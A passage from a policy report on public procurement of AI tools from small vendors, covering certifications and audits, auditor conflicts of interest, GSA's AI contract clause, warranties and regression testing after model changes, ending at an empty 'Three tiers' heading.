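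Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, which should list any exceptions and state what the auditor accepted without checking. The buyer needs the whole report, because a vendor that shows only a one-page certificate may be holding back a long list of exceptions. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For the claims tool, the opinion on the error rate would lapse when a new version of the upstream model came into use, and would stay lapsed until someone repeated the test.

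### What each document supports

A small vendor is more likely to have a certificate or a security report than a full audit. Each supports a different statement about the claims tool:

| Document | What someone examined | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's procedures for managing AI | The vendor has a process for finding and handling AI risks |
| SOC 2 Type II report | The company's controls over its information systems, during a stated period | The controls protecting claimants' files worked in that period, apart from the listed exceptions |
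| Product test | The output of one version on a set of cases | Version 3.2 omitted a decisive fact in 5 of 300 files |
| Full audit | The product, the vendor's claims about it and the practices behind them | The stated error rate is accurate, and staff follow the procedures meant to keep it low |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. A vendor whose tool omits a decisive fact from 10 percent of summaries could still meet the standard if it had measured the problem, assigned someone to it and recorded a decision to accept the risk. Certification makes the vendor more likely to notice when the tool gets worse. A buyer should also find out who checked the certifier. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against this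 standard.

Accountants write SOC 2 reports using a framework for evaluating controls over an organization's information systems. Their professional body has proposed updates to that framework, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they existed on one day. A vendor can choose to include "processing integrity," which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even then, the accountant examines the vendor's controls and doesn't count how many summaries leave out a diagnosis.

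A product test gives the most direct evidence of how the product behaves, but it doesn't show whether the vendor will retest it later. A full audit can cover both, which is why it costs the most.

### AIUC-1 and who profits from it

Newer standards are meant to fill the gap between security reports and product tests. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 for AI agents, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability. It combines an annual audit with quarterly technical retests. Quarterly retests are an improvement on an annual certificate for a product whose upstream model may change several times a year.

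The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns the AIUC-1 standard and has several ways to profit from it. According to Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificates, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification together. One investor was Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. Mann therefore has a stake in both companies when AIUC certifies a product built on an Anthropic model.

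The defense of this arrangement is that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, which is the argument Brundage and colleagues make for having insurers pay auditors. Two of their coauthors work at AIUC, and the paper recommends that governments require both audits and explicit insurance coverage when they buy frontier AI, which would enlarge AIUC's market. The paper discloses these affiliations, and the argument still has some force.

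The strength of an insurer's incentive to reject unsafe products depends on the sums involved. For example, an insurer might earn $30,000 a year in fees and premiums from a vendor and cover a loss of $1 million. If the product has a 2 percent chance of causing that loss each year, the expected cost is $20,000 and approving it is still profitable. At 5 percent, the expected cost is $50,000 and approval loses money. Unless it raises the premium, the insurer therefore has a reason to reject very risky products but not moderately risky ones. It also has little reason to care about harm that never leads to an insurance claim. Someone who wrongly loses disability benefits, for instance, may never learn that software contributed to the decision, let alone sue.

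When a vendor offers an AIUC-1 certificate, the agency should ask for the technical test results and check whether the tests covered the agency's own use. It should also ask whether AIUC insures the product and what the policy excludes.

### When a firm chooses its own auditor

Most companies choose and pay the auditors who examine them, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose customers to one who works fast and rarely objects.

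Buyers fear that a certificate may not reflect a real audit. In *Delve*, published on Substack, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) accused a compliance startup of the same name of fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped them. Inc. reported that Delve, which sold help with SOC 2 and other certifications, disputed the claims and attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates. The allegations don't establish that Delve issued false reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on turn out to be flawed. A twelve-person vendor could in principle buy a report in good faith, forward it to an agency, and later find that nobody had checked the evidence behind it.

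The accounting profession has acknowledged a milder version of the problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, an official at the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), as saying that some firms lean "too heavily" on outside compliance platforms without applying professional judgment. In May 2026 the institute, without naming any firms, warned its peer reviewers, who inspect other accountants' work, about the risk of SOC 2 jobs with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such work violates professional standards if it ignores the client's particular risks.

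Reading a single file often won't reveal this, so the AICPA tells reviewers who see warning signs to compare several, often about five from different partners. A large buyer such as GSA could do something similar by asking vendors for permission to compare reports by the same auditor. Similar wording in the introductions would mean little, but it would be suspicious if the reports for a payroll company and a medical chatbot listed the same risks, samples and exceptions. The government has its own reason to check, because FedRAMP accepts a recent SOC 2 Type II audit for entry to its lowest class.

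### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system.

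The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds and reviews impact evaluations. The researchers put 233 of them under the new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, a practice known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors under the new rules also received a bonus for accurate reports.

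Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely listed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, presumably because violations were harder to hide, so more plants paid to fix them.

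The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Random assignment stops a company from picking a lenient auditor, but an auditor on a fixed fee could still skip the work. Back-checks and bonuses address skipped work, so an agency that copied only the central pool might get weaker results.

AI products would also be harder to back-check than smokestacks. A second inspector can measure the same pollutant against the same limit, but two examiners may disagree over whether a missing fact could have changed a disability decision. The product may change before the back-check, so the vendor would have to keep the audited version available for a few months.

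Buyers can already use one warning sign from Gujarat, a cluster of reported results just below the limit. If an agency sets a maximum error rate of 1 percent and half its vendors report 0.8 or 0.9 percent, it should rerun some of the tests.

### The push to audit large developers

Governments have started to promote or require AI audits, mostly with large companies in mind. Britain has begun by trying to build a competent auditing industry. The UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. techUK's *One year on* lists the roadmap's four immediate actions: a consortium to professionalize the field, a skills framework, a study of what information auditors should get from the companies they assess, and an innovation fund. A year later, the consortium was operating under BCS, the British computing society. ICAEW (2025), an accountants' body, reported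 that the roadmap also outlined three possible models for assuring auditors' quality. These measures could eventually help an agency distinguish a competent auditor from one that approves systems without proper scrutiny, but they don't oblige a vendor to buy an audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, so that a reader can tell how hard the auditor looked:

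| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spend weeks or a few months testing one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Intentional concealment, or staff who ignore the written procedures |
| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and reading internal records | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
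| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuously verify systems and hardware, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When it appeared in January 2026, level 4 looked infeasible and level 3 very difficult at best. Many of its coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI or would gain from more auditing, but the table's last column is useful whoever does the audit. An auditor who says what an audit could have missed gives a buyer more useful information than one who just awards a seal.

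An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set threshold of computing power to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.

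However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law provides for neither random assignment nor back-checks. This leaves in place much of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although the law's safeguards may make Illinois auditors more honest. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and no state body has an explicit right to the full version. DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the auditors of large developers, and a Virginia law that requires a study of a similar idea.

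The White House has obtained a faster but weaker commitment. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The companies' dates for control standards and board reviews don't come until January, so they may hire auditors before settling all the standards those auditors will apply.

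### What a small vendor can inherit

Small vendors will want to cite these audits, which will cover upstream models they use. DLA Piper leaves open whether the published reports in Illinois will affect companies that build tools on the models.

The subject matter of these audits limits their value to most agencies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* focuses on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack carried out without human supervision. The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could comply fully even if its model omitted a medical finding from one in every 20 summaries, and an auditor working under this law would have no reason to count those omissions.

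Even a broader audit of the upstream model would cover only part of the vendor's product:

| Upstream finding | When the vendor can rely on it | What the vendor still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer protects customers' data | The vendor uses the same hosted service that the auditor examined | That its own accounts, logs and stored files are secure |
| The model refuses certain dangerous requests | The vendor uses the same version and filters, with no further training | That its instructions and tools don't weaken the refusals |
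| The developer handles incidents properly | The developer has agreed to notify its customers | That its staff read the notices and retest the product |
| The model does well on general tasks | As a reason to try the model, and for little else | How often the finished product fails on the agency's own files |

Brundage and colleagues warn that safe parts can also make an unsafe product. An audited model might reliably refuse to guess at private facts about a person, but the vendor then connects it to a records system that searches by surname. An examiner who asks about one John Smith gets a summary of a different John Smith's medical history. The model worked as the auditor described and the search worked as its programmer intended, so only a test of the whole product would reveal the problem.

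A careful vendor might write, "Our product uses the March release of this model, which an outside firm audited at the limited level in April." It could attach the public summary and list what it has added since, but it shouldn't call its own product audited. A vendor that downloads an open-weight model, which the developer lets anyone copy and run, can rely even less on an audit of that model, because the vendor controls the servers, filters and monitoring itself.

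Upstream audits are still worth having. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. A twelve-person firm can't investigate how one of the world's largest AI companies trains its models or guards them against theft. If a competent auditor has done so, the small firm's auditor can concentrate on the instructions, data connections and filters that the firm controls.

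### Making audits affordable

Frontier audits are far too expensive for small vendors. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the lowest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is ten to twenty times the $30,000 profit on the example contract above. Agencies could lower the price in several ways, but each has a weakness.

Small vendors can reduce the cost of an audit by narrowing its scope. An audit of one task, on a few hundred files, might cost about $15,000, the earlier estimate for one of the larger typical tests in Singapore's pilot. But a vendor that sets the scope can leave out the files its product handles worst, such as handwritten ones. The agency should therefore set the scope, and the auditor's opinion should list the exclusions on its first page. If the audit excludes handwriting, the agency can buy the tool for typed files only.

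A central pool could pay for the audits, as in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues mention industry levies and pools run by regulators among the alternatives to having the audited company pay, though they recommend more research before anyone picks one. The total cost needn't be large. A $15,000 audit for each of the 1,743 federal AI contracts that Dawson and colleagues counted would cost about $26 million, or 0.4 percent of the money committed to them.

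Taxpayers might object to paying for private companies' quality control, particularly when some of the products are bad. Auditing only finalists would limit the money wasted, and the public already pays for part of the winners' safety evidence through the prices they charge. The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. But checking a benefits tool mostly requires knowledge of benefits claims, and a retired claims examiner with some training in testing could do much of the work.

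The pool's operator would need to back-check enough audits to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an auditor can save $6,000 by skipping the work, and a back-check always exposes this. If one audit in ten is back-checked, cheating is unprofitable only if getting caught costs the auditor more than $60,000. At one in four, that threshold falls to $24,000, and exclusion from the pool could easily cost an auditor that much. The agency buying the product shouldn't run the pool, because an office that badly wants a tool may prefer a lenient auditor, just as the vendor does.

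Several buyers could also share one audit, limited to the vendor's procedures, filters and record of changes. Each new buyer would add a short test on its own files, because a tool can work well on one state's forms and badly on another's.

Sharing reports creates another danger if the vendor controls which ones buyers see. Suppose an auditor has a 20 percent chance of passing a given unsafe product. A vendor that hires three such auditors, each working independently, has about a 49 percent chance of at least one pass, and it can withhold the failed reports. A shared register would prevent this if auditors had to enter each job before starting and record the outcome afterward. A failed audit shouldn't exclude a vendor forever, but the next buyer should know about it and see what the vendor fixed.

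Finally, an agency can choose a winner before requiring an audit, and make the award conditional on the audit result. A vendor that wins one bid in four and needs a new $15,000 audit for every bid spends $60,000 on audits for each contract it wins. If only the winner needs an audit, the vendor spends $15,000 per contract, and knows before paying that it will get the contract if the product passes.

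By that stage, though, the program office has told its staff that the tool is coming and has turned down the other bidders, so it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The agency can guard against this by setting the pass mark in the solicitation and having an official outside the program office apply it. It should also ask the runner-up to keep its offer open for 90 days, so that rejecting the winner doesn't mean starting over. With these safeguards and payment from a pool, a small vendor could compete without buying an audit first, and the agency would still have an independent result before anyone used the tool on a real claim.

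## Contract duties and checks after the sale

An audit before the award applies to one version of a product, and the vendor may sell a different version six months later. Contract terms can cover that later period. They can also replace some of the proof an agency would otherwise demand before the award, because a vendor that expects to pay for its product's failures has a reason to look for them.

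### Promises in place of proof

A warranty is a promise about how a product will perform, with a remedy if it falls short. A vendor can offer one without first buying a certificate. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that summarizes disability claims for $150,000 a year, of which $30,000 is profit, and promises to refund $60,000 if the tool fails a test on the agency's held-back cases in the first month. At the illustrative rates used earlier, safe products fail such a test 10 percent of the time and unsafe ones 80 percent. The vendor of a safe tool therefore expects to lose $6,000 to refunds and keep $24,000 in profit. The vendor of an unsafe tool expects to lose $48,000, which is more than its profit, so it would do better not to bid.

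The refund promise doesn't deter an unsafe vendor that can't pay it. If the firm has spent its income on salaries and could repay only $10,000, it expects to lose just $8,000, and bidding is profitable again. Safe and unsafe vendors would then both willingly offer the refund, so the offer is almost worthless as evidence of safety. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay "judgment-proof," and many small AI vendors are probably close to that.

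Agencies can avoid this problem by paying in installments and holding back $60,000 until the tool passes, so they don't have to recover money from a vendor that has none. The test has to come early, though. If the agency waits until the end of the year, the vendor will have spent $120,000 and received $90,000, and a firm with no savings may not survive. Allowing one retest on fresh cases also makes sense. If the two results are independent, a safe vendor's expected loss falls to $600, while an unsafe vendor's is still about $38,000.

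This is harsher than the payment plan suggested above for prototypes, in which the agency pays the vendor for completing each test, whatever the result. In a prototype the agency is paying to learn, whereas a vendor selling a finished product has already said that it works.

The standard federal clause for commercial purchases has long included a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. This warranty covers very little if the contract describes the purpose as "AI software." The same clause has generally protected vendors from liability for consequential damages, meaning later losses caused by a defect, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Those losses could include the cost of reopening 400 wrongly decided claims.

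Insurance can cover losses much larger than the vendor's assets, but an agency should check the policy for exclusions. It may exclude AI and will usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so if a vendor closes in March and a claimant discovers an error in June, there may be nobody to pay the claim. The amount of cover should match the possible harm. Requiring $5 million of insurance for a tool that only helps staff find old files would exclude small firms for little benefit.

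A right to suspend the product doesn't depend on the vendor's wealth. It can't compensate anyone, but it limits the damage and costs the vendor nothing before the sale.

### Liability for false statements

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an owner who signs a statement without checking it can be liable. Honest mistakes don't create liability under the Act. The falsehood must also be material, meaning roughly that it could influence the government's decision to pay.

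A government lawyer can disprove a specific test result much more easily than a vague claim of high accuracy. Agencies should therefore put specific results into the contract and state that they are relying on those results.

The False Claims Act triples the damages, but that adds little when a firm can't pay the original loss. The Act also applies to individuals who knowingly cause a false claim, so closing the company doesn't necessarily protect the owner. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of what it recovers. At a twelve-person firm, the person who sues might be the employee who ran the test and knows that the boss changed the result.

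The Act penalizes vendors for lying about what they knew, but not for failures they neither knew of nor recklessly ignored. Firms that don't control their upstream model are often in this position.

### How GSA's AI clause changed

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the most developed federal attempt to write AI duties into ordinary contracts. GSA released a first draft on March 6, 2026, soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic over whether it could use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that GSA issued the draft through an update to its schedule contracts, outside the usual rulemaking process, and gave companies two weeks to comment. GSA then postponed the clause and extended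 the comment deadline to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's or model developer's policies. The draft would also have banned foreign AI, including foreign components, and made the contractor responsible for its model provider's compliance. A small vendor would have had to promise the government rights that the vendor might not have under its agreement with the model developer.

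On June 17 GSA published a redraft and asked for comments by August 3. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA had pulled back from the broad license. The redraft also excluded trade secrets from the documentation duties and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* found the new text stricter in one area, the duty to keep models ideologically neutral.

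GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause in late September as a deviation from its regulations. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. They can also choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the schedules in a November 6 update, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording may change again.

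| Term | March draft | June redraft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower | No reported return of the March wording |
| Suppliers covered | Any company providing the AI | Four roles, each with its own duties | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
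| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final text therefore keeps the 72-hour deadline but changes what triggers it. In March the deadline applied to confirmed or suspected security incidents, and PubKGroup lists a similar duty in the June text. Wiley describes the final deadline as applying to material violations of the clause. Will's report on the final text mentions no separate deadline for security incidents, but that is only weak evidence that GSA dropped it. A vendor should check its own contract for such a deadline. Vendors with FedRAMP certification must meet that program's shorter deadlines either way.

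Even the March version wouldn't have covered most behavioral failures. Its definition of an incident came from federal information security law, so a breach of claimants' files would count, but a chatbot misstating an appeal deadline probably wouldn't. An agency that wants vendors to report wrong answers has to define them as reportable in its own contract.

### What the final clause requires

The clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. It now expressly covers document and productivity tools, some of which OMB's procurement memo may exclude. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

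*Notice of changes.* The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes outputs less accurate or truthful. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice isn't advance warning. The rule also favors careless vendors, because a firm that never retests its product may never identify a change to report. An agency can close this gap by requiring a retest every month and after every upstream change.

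*Access to a replacement model.* Before retiring a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access.

*Government testing.* The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. The contractor must use its best efforts to supply the tools. The March draft would have required the contractor to supply them and let the government keep its test cases secret. Agencies should make sure their contracts still protect that secrecy.

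*Documentation on request.* The March draft would have let the government request system cards, known limitations, performance figures, and anything an agency needed for its impact assessment, but only from "existing commercial documentation." A vendor that had never measured its error rate could therefore have had nothing to hand over. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause still lets the government request documents and test methods tied to the neutrality rules. An agency that needs an error rate should order the test separately.

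*Records of what an agent did.* For AI that works in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the recorded actions, the sources the AI retrieved and the models it used. Zava quotes the clause as stating that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning." An investigator could still learn from it, for example, that the tool had opened the wrong claimant's file.

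*Termination costs.* If the government ends the contract for cause, the vendor may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the affected order. On a $150,000 order, the cap is $37,500, which is more than the vendor's $30,000 profit. The cap doesn't limit what the vendor might owe for fraud.

### Passing duties to other companies

A contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI, and must use its best efforts to vet them. Under the final definition, a supplier counts as a subcontractor if it processes, transmits or handles that data for the contract.

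If the claims tool sends medical files to an upstream model on the developer's servers, the developer seems to fit the definition. The vendor must then get the developer to accept federal contract terms. The developer may agree if it already sells to the government and has standard terms for this. If it doesn't agree, the vendor has to find another model or give up the sale.

A vendor that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers doesn't send the developer any data. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, had said it was unworkable to pass duties to the developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the vendor. Nvidia had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the final clause largely adopts that principle.

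The foreign-control requirements are harder to interpret. Contractors don't have to pass them down for a fully open model, one whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data, don't get this exception. But a developer that only publishes weights handles no government data, so it may not be a subcontractor. A small vendor that wants to use a foreign open-weight model should ask the contracting officer in writing whether the requirements apply before it builds anything.

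### Objections from industry and civil-liberties groups

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the companies with major objections. PSC welcomed the narrower license but wanted a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the clause's trigger, data "processed by" a language model, was unclear and that officers might add the clause as a precaution. GSA has since limited the clause to purchases of AI, which addresses much of that complaint.

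Civil-liberties groups mostly objected to the "unbiased AI principles," which the final text largely removes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had considered them technically and contractually unworkable and welcomed their removal. But the government can still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content," and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also sees some room for political pressure, though less than in the drafts.

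GSA replied that it had been "highly collaborative" and had reduced duplicative burdens, clarified definitions, and made the clause more commercially workable. The changes since March support this account. But the reply doesn't define ideological content, and a vendor can't test its product against an undefined standard. The government can also suspend the product at any time. That power makes sense when a tool has started to omit medical findings and needs to be suspended without delay. To keep suspensions from becoming arbitrary, the agency should record what failed and what result would let the product return.

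The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the final clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. The duties that depend on the upstream developer are probably the worst of these for a small firm. The firm can write its own documentation, keep its own logs and run its own tests, but the developer decides when to retire a model, and the firm may not learn that a hosted model has changed until the model's answers get worse. Deletion at the end of the contract is also a problem because it covers backups and derivatives, and some copies may be on another company's servers.

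GSA partly addressed this by asking for "reasonable" or "best" efforts. Those terms protect a small firm that tries and fails, but they don't guarantee the agency a replacement. The agency therefore needs its own plan in case the model becomes unavailable.

### How evidence goes out of date

A test result can become unreliable even if nobody did anything wrong. The upstream developer may update its model, the vendor may edit an instruction to fix one complaint and cause another, or the agency may introduce a new claim form. If a product has a 10 percent chance of a material change each month, the chance that an earlier test result still applies is 73 percent after three months and 28 percent after a year.

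Upstream changes can leave a vendor little time to react. In Zava's example, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Under the clause, a vendor using the model would have had until October 7 to tell the agency, leaving 54 days to choose, test and install a successor. OpenAI had scheduled its hosted testing tool to shut down on November 30 as well, so a vendor that relied on that tool would also have had to rebuild its tests in those weeks.

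A regression test is the cheapest way to check a product after it changes. The vendor runs the same cases before and after the change, grades them by the same rules, and compares the results. Repeating the test costs much less than creating it, because an examiner has already listed the decisive facts in each file. If checking a new summary against that list takes five minutes, 300 files take 25 hours, or $3,750 at $150 an hour.

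### A model replacement, step by step

In this illustrative case, examiners use the claims tool to locate documents and read the originals before deciding anything. The contract allows serious failures in at most 4 percent of summaries overall and 10 percent for any common file type. The upstream developer announces that it will retire the current model in 60 days. The vendor forwards the notice within five business days and gets access to the successor on day 10.

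It then runs its 300 regression files through both versions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 276 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 3 |

The old version failed on 9 files and the new one on 18, so the failure rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent. The new version failed on 15 files that the old one had handled correctly, and corrected six of the old failures. If the two versions were equally good, at least 15 of these 21 changes would be new failures only about 4 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

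The vendor's report should include the individual failures as well as the totals. The new version failed on 18 files, including 13 of the 40 that contain handwriting (about 33 percent) and 5 of the other 260 (about 2 percent). The agency also tests the new version on some of its held-back files and finds the same pattern.

The agency can now decide separately for each type of file. It accepts the new version for typed files and rolls back to the old version for handwritten ones. The rollback is temporary, because the developer switches off the old model on day 60. In the meantime, the vendor adds a separate program that converts handwriting to text. On day 45 the agency tests the result on 60 handwritten files that the vendor hasn't seen, and three summaries (5 percent) fail. The agency therefore accepts the new version for handwritten files too, but keeps checking because 60 files is a small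 sample. If the fix had failed, the agency would have suspended the tool for handwritten files on day 60, and examiners would have searched them by hand.

Now suppose the upstream developer had changed the model without notice, and the vendor's monthly test caught the problem after three weeks. At 200 summaries a working day, the tool would have produced about 3,000 summaries, about 400 of them involving handwriting. The agency should immediately suspend the tool for handwritten files and use the product's logs to find those 400 summaries. If the vendor took the full seven days to report the change, examiners would receive about 1,000 more summaries before anyone warned them. A contract should require notice of serious failures within one working day.

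A vendor will be tempted to hide a problem if reporting it would put it out of business. On a $150,000-a-year contract, an agency could agree to pay half of one month's fee, or $6,250, during a suspension if the upstream developer caused the failure and the vendor reported it on time. A vendor that hid the change would get nothing, and could face a False Claims Act case if it kept billing for a tool it had certified as unchanged.

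## A minimum set of evidence, scaled to the risk

A minimum evidence set is the smallest collection of evidence with which a buyer can defend a decision to buy, limit or reject a product for a given use. If an agency asked every vendor for all possible evidence, including a model card, a red-team report, an audit and a refund promise, few small firms could pay for it all. An agency buying a tool that drafts internal memos would also have little use for most of it. Several organizations have proposed what buyers should ask for, but their approaches differ.

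### Four proposals

TAIRC starts from the agency's own file, which should let a qualified reviewer reconstruct the decision without relying on the vendor's sales presentation. The file should identify the exact system, its task, the tests and their failures, the people who keep authority over decisions, and the events that would require a retest or withdrawal. It is incomplete if any of this exists only in someone's memory of a meeting. The agency writes the first document itself, so that it knows what it wants done before a vendor demonstrates the product.

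In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77 percent of the provisions, while 5.3 percent dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Kim and Kesari want states to adopt standard AI clauses, match the depth of review to the risk, and make vendors complete fact sheets. They also propose a "no test, no renewal" rule for existing contracts.

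IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from an international engineering association, describes a process for AI procurement. According to IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, the process has six parts, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. IEEE (2025) sells the 177-page standard, and a training course based on it includes 26 tools, such as scoring rubrics for vendors.

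A buyer can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to a contract. The clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The supplier must also hand over technical documentation, keep logs, and correct any breach of the clauses. A shorter version covers AI that isn't high-risk. The Commission calls the clauses a working document and says they don't represent its official position.

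All four proposals tie the evidence to the buyer's intended use and have the buyer keep checking after the contract begins. They differ most in how much they leave unspecified. The accuracy annex in the EU clauses contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell" and expects buyers without much expertise to accept whatever levels vendors propose. TAIRC's list has a milder version of this problem, since it describes a good test record but gives no pass marks. Kim and Kesari also call for testing, but they rely on fact sheets more than is justified, given how thin the answers on completed FactSheets are.

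The EU clauses are unusually explicit about who pays. If the buyer wants an audit, it pays the auditor and a reasonable fee to the supplier for cooperating, unless the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations. The supplier gets nothing extra for its other work under the clauses unless the parties agree otherwise. That work includes a written quality management system with twelve elements, which a twelve-person firm might find harder to afford than an audit.

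According to Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement*, the lighter version of the EU model clauses drops the quality system and the audit but may still often be "overkill." Sanchez-Graells warned in 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, that buyers might instead ask for too little, by calling a use low-risk to avoid the longer version.

There is little sign that anyone has tested these proposals on small firms. TAIRC reports no trial with vendors. Kim and Kesari argue that clear, standard clauses help companies that have no government-affairs staff, which is plausible, but they give no data. Legal experts drafted the EU clauses, and Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses* names a Commission department and a group of large public buyers among those consulted. Waters and Miller, in *Raising the Global Standard*, include AI vendors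 among the intended users of the IEEE standard. But according to Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, the standard's developers approached twelve agencies to try out a draft. Two looked promising, and both needed lengthy approvals. Small vendors have used the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet more than any of these.

### Three tiers

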